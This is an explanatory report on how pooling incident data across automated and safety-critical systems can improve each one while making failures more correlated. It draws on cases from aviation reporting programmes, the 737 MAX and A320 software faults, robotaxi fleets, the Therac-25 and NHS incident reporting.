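# Shared incident learning and correlated failure in automated safety-critical systems

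## What does it mean for automated systems to share incidents, and why might they fail together?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people, damage the environment or have other catastrophic consequences. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists flight controls, ventilators and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors as examples. Engineers now also build machine learning into driverless cars and medical imaging. Shared incident learning is the practice of collecting accidents and close calls from many operators of such systems, as airlines have done for decades, so that each can prevent what happened to the others. Failures are correlated when several systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. The two topics are connected because anything that passes a lesson from one system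 to another can also pass on a weakness.

When one automated system enters an unsafe state, sometimes every similar system should clearly learn from it. On November 13, 2026, a flood of data on the network of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spread instability across 17 of its 22 en route air traffic control centres, according to Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The government halted departures nationwide. The suspected cause was a newly installed router. The FAA then disabled the relevant broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, according to Scribner (2026) in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*. Those routers were already alike, so any of them could have had the same fault.

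Sharing incidents is harder when the systems differ. Suppose one company's driverless car enters a closed freeway lane, and a rival company's car has different sensors and software. The first company could share a written description, the sensor recordings, or the repaired code. The rival would learn something from any of these, but they would make the two cars alike to different degrees.

### Accidents, incidents, near misses and unsafe states

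A system is in an unsafe state when it has left its safe limits, whether or not anyone gets hurt. One example is a driverless car travelling along a closed freeway lane. Safety engineers also use a related term, hazard, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines as a situation that could give rise to harm. Its example is a syringe pump delivering the wrong dosage rate.

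An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or left its safe limits. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled its cars in November 2026 because they could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The company knew of no collisions or injuries from these events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They still count as incidents because the cars left their safe limits. An accident is an incident that causes harm, such as when one of Waymo's cars struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January. Two federal agencies opened investigations into that accident.

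A near miss causes no harm but could easily have done so. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing, at a moment when no child happens to be crossing, has a near miss. (It has also left its safe limits, so the event is an incident too. The categories overlap.)

Near misses are worth studying because often only luck separates them from accidents. The international aviation rules, as quoted by Malta's air accident investigators (BAAI) in *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, define a "serious incident" as one in which an accident nearly occurred, and say that it differs from an accident only in its result. An operator who studies a near miss can therefore learn much of what the accident would have taught, without the injuries. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that waiting for severe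 failures before updating controls is both inefficient and unsafe.

The term "incident" has no standard definition. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that in aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but the same fire is an accident if it burns someone. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for events that cause actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm an "AI hazard". A narrowly avoided crash is therefore an incident in aviation but a hazard under the OECD's definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts the lack of a shared definition among the main difficulties of AI incident reporting. If one company reports only events that hurt someone and another reports every close call, the second will look more dangerous because it reports more carefully.

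### What operators can pool

A pool is a shared collection of incidents. The argument for having one is that any single operator sees only a small part of what goes wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, points out that responsible AI companies hold detailed logs of their own systems' failures but lack breadth across the field. A failure that each company rarely sees may have happened many times across the industry.

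"Sharing an incident" can refer to five different things, though, and they differ in how much of each system ends up the same.

| What operators pool | What the receiving operator does | What the systems then have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Written reports | Reads what happened and checks its own system for the weakness | Knowledge of the problem |
| Test cases | Runs its own system through a reconstruction of the event | The situations each system must handle |
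| Raw data used for training | Adds recordings of the event to the data from which its system learns | Part of what shaped their behaviour |
| Finished fixes | Installs the same repair | The repair, including any mistake in it |
| One shared model or component | Runs the same part as everyone else | The part, including all its faults |

Of the ways to share an incident, written reports transmit the least. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suddenly stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents summarizes the event in *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026). The summary gives the number of cars and notes that passengers were stranded and no injuries were reported, but it describes the cause only as a system failure. A rival can read this and ask whether its own cars could all stop at once, but the summary gives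 it nothing to copy. Other reports are more detailed. Software companies have long relied on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes as a consistent way to identify and catalogue security flaws across many kinds of system.

An incident report can also be wrong or premature. The FAA's network contractor blamed its November failure on two incompatible types of router, and said a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. The head of the FAA blamed a bad router installation combined with a flaw in a fibre-optic line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). The accounts overlap, but an engineer elsewhere would check for different things depending on which one they received.

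Sharing test cases lets operators learn about the same problem while keeping their own solutions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends explicit routines for turning field observations into updated evaluations. For example, a company could simulate the closed freeway lane that another company's car drove into, find that its own car also drives in, and have its own engineers work out why.

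Training data has a deeper effect, since it shapes how a system behaves in situations that nobody has thought to test. McDermid and colleagues warn that two supposedly different models trained on the same data will probably share many weaknesses, even if they do not fail in identical ways. The size of this effect has to be measured, and it probably depends on how much of their total data the operators share. Adding a few hundred pooled recordings to a large private collection would probably have a smaller effect than using one common training set.

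Sharing a finished fix is the fastest way to spread it, provided that it works. Late in 2025 Waymo sent its cars a software update meant to stop them passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update, and federal investigators want to know whether the update failed. If it was inadequate, every car that received it had the same flaw.

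In the extreme case, everyone runs the same part, so any improvement or breakdown reaches all users at once. In November 2026, a routine capacity upgrade at Microsoft set off a cascade of server failures that lasted more than 24 hours and disrupted businesses, hospitals, courts and airlines in at least 74 countries, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026). These organisations were disrupted together because they all relied on Microsoft, though they had little else in common.

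A monoculture exists when many users or operators rely on the same model, data or component. The word comes from farming, where planting a single crop species raises the risk of total crop failure. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cautions against trusting the analogy too quickly, and concludes that algorithmic monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. But the paper is mainly about decisions such as hiring and lending, and the objections it considers concern people whom every institution rejects, the gaming of algorithms, and lost information. Its defence of monoculture therefore does not apply to failures such as a hundred vehicles stopping at once.

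### One in a million, or one in a thousand

Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 occasions will each fail 1,000 times in a million occasions. Their failures are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. In that case, the second system fails on one in 1,000 of the first system's 1,000 failures, so both fail together once in a million occasions.

Now suppose that the two systems always fail together. Over the same million occasions, they would both fail 1,000 times, or once in every 1,000. Each system is still as reliable as before, so testing either one alone would give the same result.

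In general:

joint failure probability = (probability that the first fails) × (probability that the second fails, given that the first has failed)

The last term, the conditional failure probability, is 1/1,000 if the systems fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Real systems usually fall somewhere between. If the second system fails in only 1/10 of the first system's failures, the joint failure probability is 1/10,000, which is a hundred times what it would be under independence.

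The conditional probability rises when systems share a common cause, meaning one fault, condition or dependency that makes several of them fail. The cause can be inside the systems, such as a shared software design, or outside them, such as a flood or a loss of cooling. McDermid and colleagues use a separate term, common mode failure, for systems that fail in the same way at the same time, and note that one event can be both a common cause failure and a common mode failure.

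Machines that run identical software will not necessarily fail at the same moment. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the theory of monoculture as holding that when institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated. This is true when they give the model the same case, but a hundred identical cars on different streets will mostly meet different cases. They will fail together only if something affects all of them, such as a bad update, a lost connection or a citywide power cut. Systems with different software can also fail together, because some inputs are hard for almost any system, a pattern that researchers describe with a "difficulty function".

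### Backups and parallel use

What a joint failure costs depends on how the systems stand to each other.

Redundancy means that a second system backs up the first. A driverless car may carry radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) in addition to cameras, so that one can detect what another misses. Air traffic control centres have backup radio transmitters and receivers, and in a typical outage switching to them seldom takes more than 60 seconds, according to Scribner. A single failure therefore does little harm, but a joint failure causes the accidents the backup was meant to prevent. If the chance of a joint failure rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, there will be a thousand times as many of these accidents.

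The same reasoning applies when developers combine several safety measures around an AI model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how much the failure modes of different techniques overlap, and recommends that future research favour techniques whose failures are highly uncorrelated with those of the leading ones. McDermid and colleagues similarly warn that using one AI model to provide assurance about another is prone to common mode failures unless the two are different models with different training data.

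In parallel use, many operators, or many machines in one fleet, run similar systems, with none of them serving as a backup for another. Every failure does some harm, and correlation does not change the average number of failures. If 100 robotaxis each freeze on one occasion in 1,000, the city gets about 100 freezes over 1,000 occasions, whether or not the failures are correlated. Independent failures would be spread over roughly 95 occasions, mostly one car at a time, while failures that always coincide would stop all 100 cars on one occasion and none on the other 999.

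Joint failure in parallel use does extra harm because it exhausts the people and equipment that could easily have dealt with the same failures spread over a year. In Wuhan, Baidu's cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers waited up to two hours, as Gioino reported in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). When a power cut darkened traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles. The head of the city's emergency management department later complained that public safety officers were having to move the cars themselves.

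The distinction is not always clear, because parallel systems often act as informal backups. A passenger stranded by one taxi company can call another, and a hospital whose computers are down can send patients elsewhere. People count on these backups even though nobody designed them as redundancy or calculated their reliability, but they don't help when the alternatives depend on the same component that failed.

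### Two claims about pooling

This report examines the claims that pooling incidents makes each system less likely to fail, and that it makes systems fail alike by raising the probability that one fails given that another has.

Sharing incidents can make each system safer while making the systems more likely to fail together. Suppose that two systems fail independently, each once in 1,000 occasions, and that sharing incidents halves each one's failures but makes the remaining ones always coincide. Each system now fails once in 2,000 occasions, so anyone who relies on just one of them faces half as many failures. But the probability that both fail together has risen from one in a million to one in 2,000, which is 500 times worse for anyone who relies on the second to back up the first. The example is deliberately extreme. If the two systems had already always failed together, sharing incidents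 would have halved their joint failures too.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that when decision-makers all adopt the same algorithm, overall welfare can fall even if that algorithm is better than what each used before, because their errors become correlated. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which recounts the proof, adds that this line of research has mostly studied one-off decisions. When correlated systems repeatedly act on a shared environment, as trading programs do in a market, their errors can also compound over time.

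## How does aviation share incidents, and has it made flying safer?

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. The United States built one in response, and it has run for fifty years. Aviation is therefore the best place to check whether pooling incidents makes each system less likely to fail.

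### The path of one report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. An airline pilot who misreads a clearance, drops below the assigned altitude and notices in time can report it online or on paper. Reporting is voluntary and open to anyone, including controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. It received fewer in February 2026, when airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the 8,846 reports and mechanics sent only 260.

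The form goes to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency. The FAA, which regulates aviation and helps to pay for the system, started the programme in 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, which NASA cannot do, and it recognised that people would not trust a reporting system run by the body that punishes them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

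At NASA, two analysts screen the report within five working days. Most of the analysts have been pilots, controllers or mechanics. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine the accounts into one record, and they may phone the pilot to clarify a detail, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A strip at the top of the form has the pilot's name and address. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, and eventually destroys the original report. NASA has never breached this confidentiality, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

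The returned strip is useful to the pilot because it proves that he or she filed a report. The FAA may still learn of the altitude violation from another source, such as a controller, and may formally find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
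- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it.

This protection is limited, although people often call it immunity. NASA passes reports of accidents or crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

If the report reveals a hazard that others could face, the analysts send an alert, with names removed, to whoever can fix it. NASA sent 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports it received. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that crews would not mistake the pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA promised to correct charts that disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern. NASA cannot order such changes. Other pilots can learn about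 the event from a monthly newsletter or a public database.

ASRS is good at revealing hazards, but it does not reliably measure how common they are. People choose whether to file reports, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify them. If reports of a problem double, the problem may have become more common, or crews may have become more willing to report it.

### Pooling the flight recorders

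Airliners continuously record their speed, altitude, control positions and much else, whether or not anyone files a report. Many airlines routinely search these recordings for problems, such as approaches flown too fast. Since October 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has let them search together. It combines the recordings with reports from crews and controllers, radar tracks and weather records. Seven airlines joined at the start, and more than 220 operators now take part, according to ASIAS.

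Airlines would not hand such data to a regulator or a rival without protection. In the early version of ASIAS, analysts queried data that stayed on the airlines' private servers and received combined results with the identities removed, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. In 2010 ASIAS added benchmarks, so that an airline could compare its own record with the industry average but not with a named competitor's. In 2015 the participants agreed to link the different records of each flight, so that an analyst can see what the crew reported, what the aircraft did and what the weather was.

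The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997, turns the findings into measures that airlines adopt voluntarily. One case involved terrain warning systems, which many airlines use. They alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground, and have nearly eliminated one of the traditional causes of airline crashes in the US. But crews reported warnings that seemed wrong or overcautious, and were starting to take them less seriously. Without these reports, the false alerts would have looked like valid ones. ASIAS analysts worked out what triggered the alerts when the aircraft was in no danger. CAST then adopted two measures to reduce them, and reports of nuisance alerts fell, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

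The process can be slow. The FAA introduced an angled approach to one of two parallel runways at Denver in 2022, after a decade of work on the risk of collision between aircraft approaching them. An audit by the transport department's inspector general, DOT OIG (2021), found that ASIAS covered airlines that accounted for 99% of US air carrier operations, but that the FAA had no robust way to prioritize its analyses. The FAA's safety inspectors could not see the national trends.

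### Who gets the credit?

The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. It credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", so by the FAA's own account, pooling incident data was only part of the cause.

ASIAS and its recorder data also cannot explain the 83% figure. CAST announced that figure in autumn 2007, when ASIAS was just starting, and adopted its first measures based on ASIAS data in 2009. ASRS and the airlines' own reporting programmes might have contributed to the figure.

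Accident rates were also falling long before any of these programmes. American Airlines' rate fell from 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 7.7 in 1966–70, according to figures reproduced in *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002). ASRS opened six years after that period ended. Jet engines, better navigation and better training could all have produced such a decline.

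There is also no comparison group of similar airlines that kept their incidents to themselves, because nearly every large US airline joined the same programmes at about the same time. The best evidence that pooling helps therefore comes from individual cases, like the terrain warnings, where one can trace a report to a repair. Such cases make it very likely that pooling has prevented some accidents, but they don't show how many.

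### What airlines actually learn from

A different approach is to test whether an airline gets safer after particular kinds of event, as Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) did for 64 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*. They used fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method for counts of rare events that compares each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences in safety between airlines don't distort the result.

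Airlines improved after accidents at other airlines as well as their own, which is direct support for shared learning. They improved after near misses only when the danger had been obvious.

In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen says people learn from a near miss only when it fits a recognised category and they know that category has caused accidents before. Otherwise the near miss looks like a success. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet made a steep, fast approach to Burbank, ran off the end of a short runway, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station. Pilots had flown that kind of approach before without harm, and each safe landing had made it seem more normal.

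Near-miss counts are hard to interpret. Over one month, surveillance equipment at Atlanta's airport recorded 21 moments when aircraft on the ground were within three seconds of a possible collision, while Memphis had only 5. But Memphis had far fewer encounters between aircraft, so its rate was higher, at about 30 per 100,000 encounters compared with 8 in Atlanta. A high rate could reflect either danger or skill at moving aircraft close together.

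Madsen's results slightly weaken the case for ASRS and ASIAS. Accidents are public and investigators publish long reports on them, so airlines could have learned from each other's accidents without any confidential pool. The pools add near misses, but airlines' learning from those was patchy. However, the data end in 2007, when ASIAS had barely begun, so the study can't show whether pooled recordings have since improved that learning. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen also said that the airline industry pays more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world.

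Haunschild and Sullivan had asked a related question about the years 1983 to 1997: do airlines learn more when their incidents have many different causes, or when the same cause keeps recurring? They sorted causes into 23 categories and measured variety as

variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. If every incident has the same cause, the score is zero. Four equally common causes give 1.39.

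Airlines learned more from varied incidents than from repeated ones of the same type. An airline whose recent incidents were one standard deviation more varied later had about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. This estimate accounts for the airline's size, age, profits and number of previous incidents. Having had more errors of one type did not reduce later errors of that type, except where the events had a single cause.

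Haunschild and Sullivan favour the explanation that varied incidents lead investigators to look beyond the easy answer, which is usually to blame the pilot. An airline executive told them of two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents had nothing obvious in common, so the airline looked deeper and found that its pressure for on-time departures had hurried both the pilot and the mechanics.

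This result doesn't directly support pooling incidents across airlines, because the benefit came from variety in an airline's own incidents and went mainly to airlines with few types of aircraft. Large carriers with mixed fleets improved instead as the whole industry accumulated experience. They may have learned from other airlines, but the measure of industry experience was total miles flown, which rises every year while technology also improves. The regressions can't separate the effect of learning from that of better technology.

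If variety does matter, a pool of incident reports is more useful when its members differ, because airlines with different aircraft, routes and procedures will have different kinds of incidents. If pooling gradually made the airlines alike, their incidents would also become more alike, and they would probably learn less from each new one.

### Washington, January 2025

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The pools already held ample evidence of the danger. Pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport since February 2020, according to the accident analysis the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board presented to Congress (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Automated tracking data showed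 that airplanes and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month.

FAA software flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The FAA's reviewers, who mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near midair collision. Madsen's first condition was not met because nobody recognized these events as near collisions, even though the danger of midair collisions was well known.

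Information also failed to reach the people who could have used it. The Army did not take part in ASIAS. The regional airline took part but had no access to the tracking data. Helicopter pilots often never learned that they had set off an airliner's collision alarm, because many helicopters lacked the same equipment. One operator that did find out changed its procedures. Local controllers had wanted to move the helicopter route since a 2013 near miss in the same area, but according to Homendy, FAA managers repeatedly failed to act on their proposals.

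Even the world's best-developed pool of incident reports can contain a clear warning of an accident for years without preventing it, because someone has to recognise the pattern and someone with authority has to act on it.

### Two faults in shared software

Airlines with different crews and routes often fly identical aircraft, so a software fault in one is present in all of them and could make them fail in the same way. Two cases show how well aviation handles such shared faults.

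The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor. On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew cut power to the motor moving the tail and landed safely, but their maintenance log entry left out the most important symptoms. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft, did not find the remedy, and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. This resembles TWA 514, but here the lesson did not reach even the next crew of the same aircraft.

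Within ten days, Boeing and the FAA had told the type's operators how pilots should respond if the system malfunctioned, but the fault remained in every aircraft. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people. Its crew had cut the power to the motor, as the warning instructed, but could not regain control. Regulators grounded the fleet within days. ASIAS lists a 737 MAX study among its 2019 work, after the first crash had exposed the problem.

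The second case went much better. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. More than a dozen people were hurt, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a particular software version. On November 28 it told the operators of about 6,000 aircraft to act, and the European regulator required the fix before each aircraft's next normal flight. Most aircraft only needed an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours to load. By December 1 fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

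The response to the A320 event, in which nobody died, was faster and more thorough than the response to the first 737 MAX crash, which killed 189 people. The main difference is that Airbus removed the cause, while Boeing and the FAA initially relied on crews to handle the malfunction. It probably helped that a safe earlier software version was available and that regulators remembered the 737 MAX.

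The A320 fault also had more potential to affect several aircraft at once. The sensors on two 737 MAXs would normally break on different days, but a burst of solar radiation could reach many A320s at the same time, so several might have pitched down on the same day. Thousands of aircraft had the same fault, which made it easy to correct, but the flawed software had also spread through the fleet as an update. To make the correction, airlines had to take many aircraft out of service on the same weekend, and some cancelled dozens of flights.

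In both cases, the response came mainly from investigators, the manufacturer and regulators who could compel a repair, not from voluntary pools. For a fault in shared software, the power to order a fix may matter more than the size of the pool.

### What an automated system lacks

Most aviation incident reports start with a person noticing something they didn't expect. A pilot who descends too early knows what altitude the controller assigned, and a pilot who hears a false terrain warning can look at the ground. An automated system has nobody in that position. If a driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian and misses them by luck, its log may show an empty road and an uneventful trip. A passenger or bystander might notice the near miss, but would not know what the car had detected or was planning to do. Proposals to copy ASRS for AI therefore need another way to identify such incidents.

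Recorded data can partly replace pilots' reports, and they capture far more events. Around Washington, the tracking data contained hundreds of close encounters a month, while pilots filed about 18 reports a year. But software can only search for what someone has defined in advance, such as two aircraft within a certain distance. People can also report something odd before anyone has a category for it, and Madsen and colleagues found that uncategorised near misses are the ones airlines fail to learn from.

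The incentives to report differ too. ASRS works by protecting individuals who fear losing a certificate and who, if flying the aircraft, share the danger with the passengers. Neither incentive applies to software, so the decision to report is made by its operator, a company that may fear lawsuits, regulators and rivals. ASIAS is the closer precedent because companies agreed to share their data.

Lessons also last longer in aviation. Airlines fly the same models for decades, in shared airspace and with largely standard procedures, so a report from one crew usually makes sense to another and stays relevant for years. A company that replaces its driving software every few weeks may receive a report about a version it no longer uses, and its engineers must then work out whether the current version has the same weakness.

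## What happened when medicine copied aviation's reporting systems?

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients at four hospitals in the United States and Canada. Three of them died as a result. Only eleven of the machines had been installed, all running software from the same manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals had no reliable way to warn each other, just as airlines had none in 1974. Health services later built reporting systems modelled on aviation's, which now collect far more reports than aviation does, but there is less evidence that these reports lead to repairs.

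### Six overdoses, eleven machines

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Producing X-rays took an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which the machine fired through a target and a filter. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it burned the patient. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL gave most of that job to software in the Therac-25.

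They explain two faults in the software. The first injured two patients in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, then changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed most changes made during that time. If she finished the correction quickly enough, one part of the program turned the turntable to the electron position while another kept the X-ray beam settings. The screen showed the correct prescription. The machine then stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Its overloaded detectors wrongly showed that the patient had received too little radiation. The first time this happened, the operator pressed the key to proceed and gave the patient a second dose.

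The second fault was in a counter. The program added one to the counter on each pass through a loop, and it checked the turntable's position whenever the counter was above zero. But the counter returned to zero after 255, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. In Yakima, Washington, an operator pressed the "set" button during one of those passes.

| Date | Hospital | What AECL told users |
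|---|---|---|
| June 3, 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | The hospital's physicist asked whether the beam could come on without being spread out. AECL's engineers said it could not. |
| July 26, 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | AECL suspected a faulty switch and told US users to check the machine's alignment. Its letter did not mention an injury. |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | AECL replied that the machine could not have caused the burn, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. |
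| March 21, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | According to the hospital's physicist, AECL said it knew of no overdoses. Its engineers suggested an electrical problem. |
| April 11, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | AECL told users to disable the cursor key, without describing the defect or the danger. |
| January 17, 1987 | Yakima, Washington | AECL phoned users nine days later with detailed instructions for avoiding the problem. |

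Nobody had told the Yakima staff about the two earlier overdoses, so they looked for other explanations for the first burn there. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin. They also trusted the machine because AECL had claimed that the repair after the Hamilton accident made it at least 100,000 times safer. A shared file containing the Marietta and Hamilton cases would probably have made them suspect the machine.

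The users eventually began pooling information themselves, on a small scale. They formed a group in 1986 at the annual conference of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, where everyone present complained about the lack of information. At the time, US law required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Hospitals did not have to report them to anyone until Congress changed the law in 1990.

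Better reporting would not have been enough, however. In September 1985 a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position. AECL agreed to add one only after the sixth overdose. Its quality assurance manager said that changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented that overdose, but AECL had not installed them nine months after those accidents.

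The Therac-20 had the same software error that caused the Therac-25 accidents at Tyler, because AECL had reused some code across the two machines. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that the Therac-20's fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using it. The students edited prescriptions in unusual ways and triggered the error, but separate circuits stopped the beam, so nobody was hurt. The Therac-25, which had no such independent backup, injured patients. Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* (2017) that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. A software fault could then disable the backup along with the system it protects.

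### Reports by the million

Around 2000, influential reports in the US and Britain urged health services to learn from incidents as airlines did. Advocates often used the example of a defective orange wire. If a mechanic finds one in an aircraft, the whole industry soon checks every aircraft of that type.

England built the National Reporting and Learning System to do the same for hospitals. Its replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events, started in July 2021, and the health service shut down the old system in June 2024, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2025). Recording is largely voluntary. Staff mostly record incidents in their own hospital's software, which passes them on to the national service, and patients and the public can report incidents too.

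The service received 829,300 records between January and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). That is about 9,200 a day, roughly as many as ASRS, NASA's aviation reporting system, receives in a month. Of the incidents with a recorded level of physical harm, 94% involved little or none, and 4,126 were fatal. Hospitals' reports now reach the national system a median of less than a day after the incident, compared with 20 days in the old system's last published figures.

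All 205 NHS trusts, which run England's public hospitals and ambulance services, sent reports that quarter, but only 573 of 6,235 general practices did. Among trusts running general hospitals, reporting rates ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 occupied bed-days. NHS England warns against using these rates to compare safety, since a low rate may mean that staff record too few incidents and a high rate may mean that they are more open about them.

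In the United States, a 2005 law created Patient Safety Organizations, independent bodies to which hospitals can send incident reports and their own analyses. Patients' lawyers generally cannot obtain this material or use it in court, though they can still obtain ordinary medical records. The law mainly protects a hospital's documents from lawsuits, unlike ASRS, which mainly protects pilots from penalties. The health department's inspector general found in *Patient Safety Organizations* that many hospitals value these organizations but find the legal protections hard to navigate.

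### Too many reports, too few investigations

The best-known criticism of these systems is that they focused on copying aviation's incident reporting rather than its investigations. In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) writes that "we collect too much and do too little", and argues that a report only triggers the useful work, which is the investigation that follows. Aviation had routinely investigated serious accidents for decades before it began collecting incident reports. Healthcare had no such history, and it mostly built online forms, categories and databases.

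Macrae complains that reports of common events crowd out more informative ones. Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million reports in England's old system. Staff could count falls separately and reserve the reporting system for serious or surprising events. Airline safety investigators worry about receiving too many reports, while hospitals often celebrate an increase.

More detailed forms would not help much either. If a nurse gives a patient someone else's medicine, that alone is reason to investigate, and the first account of how it happened is often wrong.

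Macrae also objects to using the number of reports to measure safety, citing Kaveh Shojania's 2008 paper *The frustrating case of incident-reporting systems*. Reports can fall because staff have got used to a problem. ASRS counts can't measure safety either, but NASA doesn't use them to judge airlines. Health authorities increasingly use report counts to hold hospitals to account, which gives hospitals a reason to manipulate them.

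Who receives the report may matter as well. Many hospital systems send it to the reporter's manager, who may be responsible for the problem or may use the report to discipline staff. Airlines typically send reports to a separate safety team that answers to the board.

### How much harm do the reports miss?

Macrae's paper presents an argument without measurements. The best test of that argument comes from HHS OIG, which looked for harm in the medical records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured each event. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) gives the main result, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports the detailed numbers.

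The hospitals' answers covered 266 harm events. Their systems had captured 94 of these (35%) and missed 49%, and the inspectors could not tell for the other 16%. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly.

Even when a hospital knew about an event, it usually did little. Among 48 captured events with enough information, hospitals investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to a change such as new training or closer monitoring. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside authorities, and they reported five of those.

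These results support Macrae's view that investigation is the weak point, but they show a problem with his remedy. If hospitals discouraged routine reports, they might lose some of the serious cases they already struggle to recognise.

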